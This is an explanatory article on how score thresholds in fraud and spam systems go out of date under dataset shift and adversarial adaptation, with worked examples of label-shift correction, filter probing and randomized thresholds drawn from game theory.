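# How automatic-decision thresholds go out of date when cases change and adversaries adapt

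## How a confidence threshold routes cases, and how it can go out of date

A confidence threshold is a cutoff on a model's score that determines whether software handles a case alone or a person may look at it. The model scores every incoming case, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator decides in advance which scores lead to which action. Banks use such cutoffs to screen payments for fraud, email providers to filter spam, and online platforms to remove posts that break their rules.

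Operators set the threshold using past cases. The cases then change, sometimes for innocent reasons and sometimes because fraudsters and spammers have learned what gets through, but the software keeps applying the old threshold. A score of 0.95 that indicated near-certain fraud last year may be much weaker evidence of fraud today.

### Routing by score

Fraud systems commonly use two cutoffs. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes the basic rule, in which the system approves payments that score at or below the lower cutoff, blocks those that score at or above the upper cutoff, and sends the rest to an analyst. The outer ranges are the automatic bands, and the middle range is the review band. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) describes the same three outcomes, with cutoffs that each institution chooses.

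Working systems are more complicated. In the fraud system that *ARMS* (2020) describes, the score feeds a list of rules that accept, flag or decline a payment. A rule can also depend on the payment's own features, so a large amount can trigger an alert by itself. According to *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020), the most modern systems settle most alerts through mobile apps and messages, and analysts handle the ones that can't be settled that way. Two cutoffs can also guide analysts instead of replacing them. *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) applies them to the scores of bank accounts so that analysts can concentrate on the riskiest accounts.

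The theory behind the review band comes from work on machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of degraded characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow assigned a loss to every possible outcome, including giving no answer, and defined the best machine as the one with the lowest expected loss. Losses can differ between mistakes, since misreading a 4 as an asterisk does less damage than misreading it as a 9.

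In the simplest version of this reject rule a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and a refusal costs *c*, a number below one half. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Blocking the payment is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, approving it is a mistake with probability *p*, and handing it to an analyst costs *c* for certain. The cheapest action is therefore:

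- block if *p* > 1 − *c*
- approve if *p* < *c*
- review if *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.2 and 0.8. The paper points out that the rule doesn't require the exact probability, because once *p* is known to exceed 0.8, the decision is the same whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96. The estimate of *p* does have to fall on the correct side of the cutoff.

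The same reasoning applies when the two mistakes have different costs, and in fraud they rarely cost the same. If a review costs *r*, a wrongly blocked payment costs *B* and a missed fraud costs *M*, the upper cutoff is 1 − *r*/*B* and the lower cutoff is *r*/*M*. If a review costs $2, a wrongly blocked payment $20 and a missed fraud $200, the system should block payments with a fraud probability above 0.90 and approve those below 0.01.

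An operator with a fixed team of analysts may prefer to start from the number of cases the team can handle. Chow's 1957 paper also allows for this, offering the alternative goal of minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then showed that one can compute the error rate from the rejection rates alone. Cases on the edge of rejection have a probability of error exactly equal to the cutoff, so one can add up the errors from the number of cases at each cutoff level without knowing the correct answers.

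All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are the true ones. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate cutoff for each class. A live fraud model has only estimates, which are based on old cases.

### The measures, and a running example

Take a payment system that handles 1,000,000 payments a day, 1% of them fraudulent. It blocks automatically from a score of 0.90, and in doing so it blocks 80% of the fraud and 0.1% of the good payments. One day then looks like this:

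| | Blocked (0.90 or above) | Reviewed or approved (below 0.90) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Good | 990 | 989,010 | 990,000 |
| Total | 8,990 | 991,010 | 1,000,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are bad, here 1%. The *true positive rate* is the share of bad cases that score above the blocking cutoff (80%), and the *false positive rate* is the share of good cases that do (0.1%). *Precision* is the share of blocked cases that are bad, here 8,000 of 8,990, or about 89%. The true and false positive rates are each calculated from a single row of the table, but precision uses both rows, so it also depends on how many bad and good cases arrive.

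A model is *calibrated* if its scores match outcomes, so that nine in ten of the payments it scores at 0.9 are fraudulent. If the scores in the example were perfectly calibrated, precision would be at least 90%. It is 89%, so the model is slightly overconfident. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell fraudulent payments from legitimate ones, as it would be in this example if it gave every payment a score of 0.01.

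Researchers call it *selective prediction* when a model answers only if its confidence is high enough. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a model by its *coverage*, the share of cases it handles alone, and its *selective risk*, the error rate among those cases. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, writes both with a selection function *g* that equals 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains:

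coverage = E[*g*]  and  selective risk = E[*g* × loss] / E[*g*]

Suppose analysts in the example review 20,000 payments a day, including 1,500 of the 2,000 unblocked frauds. The software decides the other 980,000, so coverage is 98%. It wrongly blocks 990 payments and wrongly approves 500, so its selective risk is 1,490 in 980,000, or 0.15%. That rate is very low, but it doesn't show that one in nine blocked customers did nothing wrong. Deng sets a separate limit for each band, one on the share of fraud among approved payments and another on the share of good payments among blocked ones.

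A stricter cutoff generally lowers both risk and coverage, and the *risk-coverage curve* plots this tradeoff. An operator can set a risk target and look for the cutoff that meets it with the most coverage. However, the curve is specific to one distribution of cases, and future payments may follow a different one.

### Four causes of decay

Moving a cutoff changes how far down a ranked list of cases the system blocks, but not the order of the cases. Most recalibration has the same limit. Platt scaling passes the scores through an S-shaped curve and isotonic regression through a curve that never falls, so neither can move a case below one it originally outscored. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that such rescaling has limited value for selective classifiers, because a better order requires a different score. To judge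 whether a new cutoff will help, an operator therefore has to check how the change in cases affected the ranking.

Fraud can become more common without looking any different. Suppose a gang buys a large batch of stolen card numbers and uses them exactly as earlier card thieves did. The base rate of fraud rises from 1% to 3%, but fraudulent and good payments each look the same as before. This is called *label shift*. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) illustrates it with an epidemic, during which a person with given symptoms becomes more likely to have the disease, although the disease causes the same symptoms as before. In the payment system, the true and false positive rates stay at 80% and 0.1%, but the real probability of fraud behind each score rises. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of fraud grow by the same factor for every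 payment, so the ranking of payments stays the same. If the operator knows the new base rate, they can move the cutoff or correct the scores using the method in *Shift Happens* (2021).

The mix of cases can also change while each kind of case stays as risky as before, which is called *covariate shift*. In December, for example, the system receives many more late-night gift-card purchases, but such a purchase is just as likely to be fraudulent as it was in June. If the scores are right for every kind of payment, the ranking remains valid, and so do Chow's cutoffs, because his cost reasoning applies to each payment separately. However, the review band may suddenly hold more payments than the analysts can read. The change may also affect only one part of the population, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls local covariate shift, and averages over all payments may then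 barely move.

Covariate shift does serious harm when it brings in cases of a kind nearly absent from the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where good and bad examples overlap, from novel ones, which resemble nothing in the training data. Ambiguous payments tend to get middling scores, so they fall in the review band. A novel payment can get any score, including one deep inside an automatic band, and neither the ranking nor the calibration is reliable for such payments.

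In *concept shift*, the relation between features and labels changes. Suppose a delivery address that differs from the billing address has been a strong sign of fraud. A large retailer then opens parcel lockers, and many honest customers start sending their orders there. The model still scores these orders above payments that are now more suspicious, so its ranking is wrong. Raising the cutoff enough to release the locker orders would also release every real fraud with the same scores. A lasting fix requires a model that has learned the new pattern, perhaps with a new feature that marks an address as a locker. *Shift Happens* calls concept shift generally hard to adapt to because the relation has changed in an unknown way.

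These categories are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift. As applicants earn more, a model that rates them by income slowly fails. But this is covariate shift only while a given income still signals the same risk. Once the same salary provides less financial security than it used to, it is concept shift. Label shift also changes the probability behind a score, but unlike concept shift, it changes the odds for all cases by one common factor.

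Finally, people change their cases on purpose. A fraudster with a thousand stolen cards can make small purchases and note which ones go through, which is called *probing*. If orders under $50 from accounts older than a month pass, the fraudster soon switches to small orders from old accounts. This *adversarial adaptation* resembles concept shift in its effect on the probabilities, because features that used to indicate safety no longer do, but here the change is a response to the cutoff. The adapted frauds score like ordinary payments. A cutoff low enough to block them would also block honest customers, and the fraudster could then probe again. Hendrickx and colleagues list deliberately misleading examples among the sources of novelty, but a fraud that looks ordinary will also pass a novelty check.

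An operator who sees only scores cannot easily tell these causes apart. Suppose the number of blocked payments jumps from 8,990 to 12,000. If fraud has become more common, a score of 0.90 now means a higher probability of fraud than before, and the operator should lower the cutoff. If the mix has moved toward risky kinds of payment that the model scores correctly, the cutoff can stay the same. If honest customers have started using parcel lockers, the operator should block more cautiously until a new model is ready. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) likewise states that a shift cannot be corrected without some assumption about what changed.

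### Why the decay can go unseen

True outcomes would settle the question, but they come late. In fraud, they come from investigations, customer disputes, police work and chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a payment after the cardholder complains. The *label delay* is the time between a decision and reliable knowledge of whether it was right. With a delay of 30 days, the system in the example makes 30 million decisions before it has the outcomes of the first day.

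Decisions also determine which outcomes anyone learns. A blocked payment never goes through, so no chargeback can show whether it was fraudulent, and an honest customer may complain or just shop elsewhere. Nobody examines an approved payment unless a victim notices it. Analysts look at every case in the review band, which produces fresh labels, but those labels cover middling scores and reveal little about the bands where the software acts alone.

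In the running example, a chart of scores can look the same whether fraudsters quit or learn to evade the model. Suppose half of them learn to make payments that the model cannot distinguish from good ones. The system then blocks 4,995 payments in a day, made up of 4,000 old-style frauds, 5 disguised frauds and 990 good payments. Now suppose that half of the fraudsters retire instead and honest payments replace theirs. The system again blocks 4,995 payments, this time 4,000 frauds and 995 good payments. The two days match at every other score as well, so a manager could read either chart as a drop in crime. However, 1,000 frauds escape blocking on the day of the retirements, compared with 5,995 on the day of the disguises.

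Deng proves the general version. For any set of automatic decisions whose outcomes are still unknown, there is a possible world in which all of them are right and another in which all of them are wrong, and both are consistent with everything the operator has observed so far. So no procedure that relies on features, scores and old labels can guarantee the current error rate unless the operator adds an assumption about how much the truth can have changed since those labels. Deng's method combines such an assumption with random audits, in which analysts review a random sample of the automatic decisions. Each audit takes analyst time immediately, but its label still arrives only after the delay.

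## What a change in base rate does to a fixed cutoff

Label shift is the easiest of the four causes to work through, because only the base rate changes. The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) at a given cutoff stay the same, but precision changes.

Let π be the base rate. Of all payments, a share TPR × π are frauds that the system blocks, and a share FPR × (1 − π) are good payments that it blocks. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

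precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

The number of frauds blocked for each good payment blocked is (TPR/FPR) × π/(1 − π). The first factor depends on the model and the cutoff, and in the running example it is 0.80/0.001, or 800. The second factor is the odds of fraud among all payments, which the model does not affect. With fraud at 1%, those odds are 1 to 99, so the system blocks about eight frauds for every good payment it blocks. If fraud falls to about one payment in 800, about half of the blocked payments are good, even though the model separates fraud from good payments as well as before.

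The table shows the running example at three base rates, assuming the review band still receives 15% of the frauds and 1.9% of the good payments.

| | Fraud at 0.2% | Fraud at 1% | Fraud at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 2,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Frauds blocked | 1,600 | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| Good payments blocked | 998 | 990 | 970 |
| Total blocked | 2,598 | 8,990 | 24,970 |
| Precision | 62% | 89% | 96% |
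| Payments sent to review | 18,950 | 20,000 | 22,626 |
| Frauds approved without review | 100 | 500 | 1,500 |

### When fraud falls

When fraud drops from 1% to 0.2%, total blocks fall by 71% and losses fall too. Complaints from wrongly blocked customers hold steady, because the system still blocks about 1,000 good payments a day. Much of this is real improvement, but a manager watching these figures could miss that 38% of the blocked payments are now good, up from 11%.

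No honest customer is more likely to be blocked than before, but the bank now stops fewer frauds for each wrongful block. It used to stop 8,000 frauds a day with about 1,000 wrongful blocks, and it now stops 1,600 with the same number of wrongful blocks.

A filter that works well can lower the base rate of what it is meant to catch. Stucchio, who built a fraud detector in a previous job, recalls that fraudsters gave up because fraud had become too much trouble. In his account, which uses made-up round numbers, fraud fell from 10% of transactions to 1%. The detector still caught half of the fraud and still flagged about 5.5% of good transactions, but its precision fell from 50% to 8%. It took some diagnosis to find that nothing was wrong with the model.

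### When fraud rises

When the fraud rate rises, a fixed cutoff becomes more precise. At a base rate of 3%, 96% of blocked payments are fraudulent, so an operator who watches only blocked payments would conclude that the system is improving.

The harm comes from the payments the system approves without review. It still approves 5% of frauds, but with 30,000 frauds that is 1,500, three times as many as before. Among approved payments, fraud rises from about 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 630. Analysts also receive 2,600 more payments a day than their usual 20,000. If they can't keep up, the operator has to narrow the review band, possibly by approving more payments without review when fraud has become more common.

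A change in the base rate therefore improves one automatic band and makes the other worse, which is a good reason for separate limits like Deng's.

### Correcting the scores

An operator who knows the new base rate can correct every score without retraining the model. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how a case's probability should change when only the base rate changes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction for any number of classes. They multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

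With two classes the correction is simpler in odds, where a probability *p* has odds *p*/(1 − *p*). If π is the old base rate and π′ the new one, then:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

When fraud falls from 1% to 0.2% of payments, the overall odds of fraud fall from 1/99 to 1/499, which means they are multiplied by 0.198. A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9. Multiplying those by 0.198 gives odds of 1.79, so a payment that scores 0.90 now has about a 64% chance of being fraudulent.

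Running the calculation backwards gives the cutoff that keeps the old meaning. A corrected score of 0.90 means odds of 9, so the uncorrected odds must be 9/0.198, or about 45, which corresponds to a score of 0.98. The operator can either correct the scores and leave the cutoff at 0.90, or leave the scores alone and raise the cutoff to 0.98, but doing both would count the change twice.

In the earlier example, wrongly blocking a payment cost $20 and reviewing one cost $2. Blocking a payment that has a 36% chance of being good costs about $7 on average, so the bank should have an analyst review it instead. The bank can also raise the lower cutoff, below which it approves payments automatically, from 0.01 to 0.048, because a payment that scored 0.048 at the old base rate now has a 1% chance of being fraudulent. If fraud instead rises to 3%, the upper cutoff should fall from 0.90 to 0.75 and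 the lower cutoff from 0.01 to 0.003.

The probability of fraud at which a bank should refuse a payment depends on the costs, but the score that corresponds to that probability also depends on the base rate. In Elkan's example, refusing a good card payment costs the bank $20, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a fraudulent one costs its full amount, and approving a good one earns 2% of its amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, even though the payment is very probably legitimate. That 4% stays the same however common fraud is. But if fraud falls from 1% to 0.2% of payments and the scores aren't corrected for the change, the score that corresponds to a 4% chance of fraud rises from 0.04 to about 0.17.

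The correction has to start from accurate probabilities. Elkan points out that his theorem concerns true probabilities, however anyone estimates them. The model in the running example was slightly overconfident, so a score of 0.90 really means a little less than 0.64 after the change. (That is also why precision in the whole blocking band can be 62%, below the figure for its least suspicious payments.)

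The old base rate in the formula must also be the one the scores reflect, which may never have been the rate in live traffic. Saerens and colleagues start from medical studies that recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A fraud team creates the same mismatch when it discards most good payments to balance its training set. Unless someone has since adjusted the model's scores, π in the formula is 50%, whatever share of real payments was fraudulent at the time.

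Even a reasonable correction can lead a system to approve cases it shouldn't. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjusted one model's scores for a small group of lung cancer patients with a lower death rate. The share of patients sent to human review fell from 100% to 42.5%, but the system released without review 39% of the patients who died within two years.

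### Estimating the new base rate from the flag rate

With a label delay of 30 days, nobody knows today's base rate. The operator does know the flag rate *q*, the share of payments that the system blocks. It consists of the blocked frauds and the blocked good payments:

*q* = TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)

Solving for π gives:

π = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

On the day with 2,598 blocks, *q* is 0.2598%. Subtracting the false positive rate of 0.1% leaves 0.1598%, and dividing by 0.799 gives 0.2%, the correct fraud rate. The flag rate alone would have understated the drop, since it fell by a factor of 3.5 when fraud fell by a factor of 5.

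This is the two-class form of black-box shift estimation, which *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* introduced under that name in 2018. With more classes, one records how often the model assigns each label to cases from each true class, then solves a system of linear equations. Epidemiologists had already published a version in 1966, in a comparison of a screening test with a reference test, and Saerens and colleagues describe the calculation as standard procedure.

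The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the formula only uses how often the model blocks each kind of payment. The model does have to block frauds at a different rate from good payments, or the denominator is zero. The old data must include examples of every class that occurs now. Most importantly, each class must have the same mix of features as last year. The model's output depends only on a payment's features, so it will then block the same share of each class as before, and the operator can use last year's TPR and FPR in today's equation.

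When fraud is rare, a small error in the FPR can greatly distort the estimated fraud rate. If the system really blocks 0.15% of good payments and the operator believes it blocks 0.1%, the estimate on the quiet day is 0.26% instead of 0.2%. Small volumes also make the estimate noisy. A shop with 10,000 payments a day and 0.2% fraud would expect 26 blocks a day, but could easily have 16 or 36 by chance, which gives estimates of 0.08% and 0.33%. With fewer than 10 blocks, the estimate is negative. Averaging over several weeks reduces the noise, but the estimate then partly reflects last month's fraud rate. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* acknowledges this tradeoff and recommends correcting a model only when a shift has probably happened, since an unnecessary correction can make a good model worse.

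*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* tested the formula on Amazon reviews, with the share of positive reviews in place of the share of fraud. When that share differed by 50 percentage points between the training and test data, the raw count of predicted positives was off by about 17 points on average. The formula cut the error to about 9 points. Its occasional very large errors came from training sets in which one class made up only 2% of the examples, as is common in fraud detection, because a true positive rate measured on so few positives is unreliable.

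Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses all the scores instead of only the count above a cutoff. It starts with the old base rate, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of two artificial classes and tested it on samples in which one class made up only 10%. On average, the confusion-matrix formula estimated that class's share at 18.1% and the iterative method at 14.7%. Both estimates erred toward the training mix, but correcting the scores with them still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.1% and 93.6% respectively, compared with 94.0% using the true base rate. In the Amazon experiment, the iterative method had an average error of under 3 points for the same 50-point change.

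*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Salil S., 2026) presents a newer estimator that adjusts the base rate after every case. The paper reports better results than earlier likelihood methods on two standard sets of images and mentions fraud detection as a possible use. Like the older methods, though, the estimator assumes that the cases within each class haven't changed, and fraudsters have a strong incentive to change theirs.

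### When fraudsters evade the model instead of leaving

Suppose fraud stays at 1%, but most fraudsters learn to make payments that look like good ones, so the true positive rate falls from 80% to 20%. The system now blocks 2,000 frauds and 990 good payments, or 2,990 in all. The formula still uses a true positive rate of 80%, so it estimates the fraud rate as (0.299% − 0.1%) / 0.799, or 0.25%. The operator wrongly concludes that fraud has fallen by three quarters.

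A real decline to 0.25% would produce nearly the same results for the day. The table compares the two cases, assuming the disguised frauds score exactly like good payments.

| | Usual day | Real decline | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 10,000 | 2,491 | 10,000 |
| Total blocked | 8,990 | 2,990 | 2,990 |
| Precision | 89% | 67% | 67% |
| Base rate from the formula | 1% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
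| Payments sent to review | 20,000 | 19,014 | 19,014 |
| Frauds found in review | 1,500 | 374 | 514 |
| Frauds approved without review | 500 | 125 | 7,486 |

Precision is the same in both cases, so the operator could not tell them apart even by investigating every blocked payment perfectly. The review band gives some evidence, because a few disguised frauds land there by chance, as a few good payments do. Analysts who recognize them would find 514 frauds instead of 374. But both numbers are far below the usual 1,500, and an operator who already believes fraud is falling may take either as confirmation.

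If the operator corrects the scores for a base rate of 0.25%, the upper cutoff comes out almost right. After the correction, a payment with a score of 0.90 has a 69% chance of being fraudulent. This is accurate under both a real decline in fraud and evasion, because both leave fewer recognizable frauds near the top. The correction also raises the lower cutoff from 0.01 to 0.039. A real decline would justify this, but under evasion the cutoff should stay at 0.01, because the disguised frauds are spread among the payments that look safest. Raising it means that analysts stop reviewing payments with up to a 1.7% chance of being fraudulent, although the bank's costs justify review above 1%.

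In the extreme case, every fraudster escapes recognition, so the system blocks fraudulent and good payments at the same rate. The flag rate is then 0.1% however much fraud there is, and the formula gives zero. Stucchio makes the same point about methods that use the whole distribution of scores. If fraudulent payments score exactly like good ones, the distribution is the same at every base rate and can't be used to estimate how much fraud there is.

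Real evasion is usually less complete. Fraudsters who change their payments only enough to score 0.85 will leave a bulge just below the cutoff, which a test on the score histogram might detect. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* also proposes a check on the label-shift assumption. The operator reweights the old labelled cases to the estimated base rate and compares their features with those of the new cases. A poor match suggests that at least one class has changed. But a perfect disguise passes this check too, because the new payments in the example look exactly like a mixture of 0.25% old-style fraud and 99.75% good payments.

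Stucchio tried to relax the assumption by letting the scores of frauds change moderately while those of good transactions stayed the same. In one simulation, his method estimated a base rate of 2.25% when the true rate was 2.34%. It gave more accurate calibration curves than a method that adjusted only the base rate, but was generally worse at estimating the base rate. The method depends on frauds not having changed too much, and he did not consider it ready for production.

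A change in honest customers' behavior can also make the formula's estimate wrong. If a new shopping habit doubles the false positive rate to 0.2% while fraud stays at 1%, the system blocks 9,980 payments and the formula gives a base rate of 1.12%. An operator who trusts that estimate will lower the cutoff and block even more honest customers.

The Amazon experiment included a milder version of evasion, in which the share of positive reviews changed because only one product category gained or lost reviews. Methods that adjust for label shift became less accurate, while unadjusted counts became more accurate because two of their errors partly cancelled out. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* concludes that adjustment can do harm when the classes themselves change.

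True labels can help distinguish evasion from a real decline in fraud. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that detecting label shift requires labels from before and after the change, but fewer than detecting concept shift, because it only requires estimating the share of each class. In the payment system, the most useful labels are those of approved payments. A random sample of 2,000 approved payments would contain about 15 frauds if fraudsters were evading detection, and most likely none if fraud had really declined.

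## Game theory of fixed, hidden, randomized and moving thresholds

To disguise a payment as a good one, a fraudster has to know what the system approves. A few test payments can reveal this if the system applies a fixed threshold to something the fraudster controls, such as the amount. Suppose a bank declines card payments above a secret limit somewhere between $0 and $1,000. The fraudster tries $500, then $750 if the payment goes through or $250 if it doesn't. Each result halves the range that could contain the limit, so ten tries locate it to within a dollar and 17 to within a cent. The number of tries is the base-2 logarithm of the range divided by the precision, rounded up.

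Declines can lengthen the search, because about half of the ten tries fail and the bank may freeze the card each time. A fraudster who can lose only two cards has to approach the limit from below in smaller steps, and may need 45 tries. With only one card to lose, the search could take almost a thousand. A gang with a large batch of stolen cards can still finish in ten.

### Learning a filter from its decisions

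Real filters combine many features, but probing them can still take few queries. Lowd and Meek (2005) formalized the problem in *Adversarial Learning* for an attacker who can submit any case and see whether the filter blocks it. The attacker starts with one case that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The attacker also has an ideal case in mind, such as the spam message that sells best, and every departure from it makes a case less useful. The goal is to find the most useful case that passes, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter. Lowd and Meek call a type of filter learnable if some method always achieves this goal with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the filter's description.

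Their main result concerns linear filters, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and block the case if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close to the lowest possible cost as desired:

1. Turn the blocked case into the passing one, changing one feature at a time. When the decision flips, the last feature changed must matter.
2. Search along that feature, by halving, for a case right at the boundary. Then step back from the boundary by a known amount.
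3. From there, change each of the other features alone until the decision flips. The size of the change reveals that feature's weight.
4. Return to the ideal case and change only the feature that lowers the sum most per unit of cost, until the case passes.

Steps 2 and 3 run the same kind of search used to find the dollar limit, once for each feature, so the number of queries again grows with the logarithm of the precision. A filter with 50 features takes roughly 50 such searches.

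Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in an email, have no range to halve. Lowd and Meek proved that determining whether a given word can ever change the decision is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Even without knowing this, an attacker can use a simple method to find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided every changed word counts equally. The method starts from a message that passes and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the result still passes.

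Lowd and Meek tried this on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the attacker could use the 1,000 most common words, the method typically needed 12 word changes and about 10,000 queries to get a message past the first filter, and 34 changes and about 25,000 queries to get one past the second. It never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. It couldn't start in 28% of runs against the first filter and 16% against the second, because swapping words in the body of the email never revealed one that mattered.

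All of this assumes that the filter stays the same and always gives the same answer to the same input. Lowd and Meek left filters with noisy or changing answers as an open problem.

### Drawing the threshold at random

An operator can make the answers inconsistent on purpose. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, worked out how to do this best. In their game, a user of the system is an attacker with probability *p* and an ordinary user otherwise. The attacker chooses an attack *v* that brings a reward *R*(*v*), and pays a cost *c*<sub>d</sub> if the defender detects it:

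attacker's payoff = *R*(*v*) − *c*<sub>d</sub> if detected, and *R*(*v*) if not

The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also pays *c*<sub>fa</sub> for each false alarm:

defender's payoff = −(attacker's payoff) − [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × *c*<sub>fa</sub> × (share of ordinary users flagged)

The factor (1 − *p*)/*p* is the number of ordinary users per attacker. Both sides choose at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

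An attacker who knows the threshold does best with the largest attack below it, and a defender who can predict that attack does best with a threshold that catches it. Fixed choices therefore rarely form an equilibrium, and the defender usually has to randomize. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender loses nothing by considering only thresholds on the attacker's reward, however many features the system records. The defender draws a value *t* at random and flags any behavior that would be worth at least *t* to an attacker.

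Suppose a marketplace pays its sellers immediately and screens their accounts overnight. Each seller withdraws $100, $200, $300 or $400 a day. One seller in 100 is a fraudster. If the platform suspends a fraudster's account, the fraudster keeps the money already withdrawn but loses $500 in future thefts. Among honest sellers, 80% withdraw $100, 10% withdraw $200, 6% withdraw $300 and 4% withdraw $400. Wrongly suspending an honest seller costs the platform $20.

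If the platform never suspends anyone for withdrawing $100, the fraudster can safely take $100. To make taking $200 no more attractive, the platform has to detect a $200 withdrawal with probability 0.2, because 200 − 0.2 × 500 = 100. The same calculation gives 0.4 for $300 and 0.6 for $400. The platform can achieve these probabilities by drawing a new threshold for every seller: $200, $300 or $400 with probability 0.2 each, and no threshold with probability 0.4.

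The table compares this with fixed thresholds that the fraudster knows. The platform's cost is the fraudster's net gain plus the cost of wrongful suspensions among 99 honest sellers.

| Suspend sellers who withdraw | Fraudster's net gain | Honest sellers suspended | Platform's cost per 100 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 or more | $100 | 20% | $496 |
| $300 or more | $200 | 10% | $398 |
| $400 | $300 | 4% | $379 |
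| Any amount (no suspensions) | $400 | 0% | $400 |
| More than a random threshold allows | $100 | 6.8% | $235 |

The random threshold limits the fraudster to the same $100 as the strictest fixed one, but suspends about a third as many honest sellers.

The theorem of Dritsoula and colleagues gives the same steps. Above the lowest reward in play, each threshold gets a probability equal to the increase in reward divided by the detection cost, here 100/500, or 0.2. The starting level depends on false alarms. Raising all four detection probabilities by one percentage point would gain the platform $5 per fraudster but cost it $19.80 in wrongful suspensions, so it starts at zero. If a wrongful suspension cost only $4, the same increase would cost $3.96, and the platform would keep raising the probabilities until they reached 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. (The example doesn't let the fraudster give up and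 leave, which would then be the better choice.)

In the theorem's equilibrium, 40% of fraudsters take $200, 24% take $300, 16% take $400 and the rest take $100. Across the three higher amounts, fraudsters are spread in the same proportions as honest sellers. A seller at any of these amounts therefore has the same 3.8% chance of being a fraudster, and the fraudsters' adaptation has left the platform unable to use the amount to distinguish between these sellers. Catching a fraudster is worth $500 and suspending an honest seller costs $20, so at 3.8% the expected benefit of a suspension equals its expected cost.

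Publishing the detection probabilities would do no harm, since the fraudster earns $100 on average whichever amount they choose. Only the draw for each seller has to stay secret. The platform also doesn't have to assume that the fraudster is rational, because, as Dritsoula and colleagues point out, the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees the defender's expected payoff whatever the attacker does.

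A randomized threshold deters attackers only if the penalty for being caught is large enough. If a suspended seller can easily open another account, so that suspension costs only $200, a seller who takes $400 still gains $200 even when detection is certain. In the numerical examples of Dritsoula and colleagues, attackers likewise attack at full strength and accept detection once the reward is large enough compared with the penalty. Attackers who can retry easily can also average out the randomness, which is how some experiments have defeated randomized filters.

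Another assumption is that the attacker keeps the reward after detection. Dritsoula and colleagues say that this suits fake news and malicious apps but not spam, because a spammer gains nothing from an email that the filter blocks. It also doesn't suit payment fraud that the bank stops in time. If a blocked fraudster gets nothing and loses nothing else, the bank has to block 50% of $200 frauds, 67% of $300 frauds and 75% of $400 frauds to hold the average gain to $100. The blocking probability still has to rise with the amount, but the 0.2 rule no longer applies.

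### Publishing the rule or hiding it

Many people who adjust to a rule are not criminals, such as a loan applicant who gets an extra credit card just to look more creditworthy. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt and colleagues, models this as a game in which the operator publishes a rule and people then change their features if the benefit of approval outweighs the effort or expense of the change. The operator tries to classify them correctly by their original features.

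*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with results from 1 to 100, in which applicants with 50 or more are qualified. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and each point added to a result subtracts 1/3 from that gain. The operator can avoid all mistakes by publishing a threshold of 52. Applicants at 50 and 51 will raise their results to 52, but an applicant at 49 would gain nothing by adding the three points needed.

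This defense needs no secrecy, but it works only if unqualified people find the bar too hard to reach. A limit on payment amounts doesn't meet that condition, because a fraudster who lowers a payment from $501 to $499 gives up only $2. A bank therefore can't expect a published, fixed limit to keep fraudsters out.

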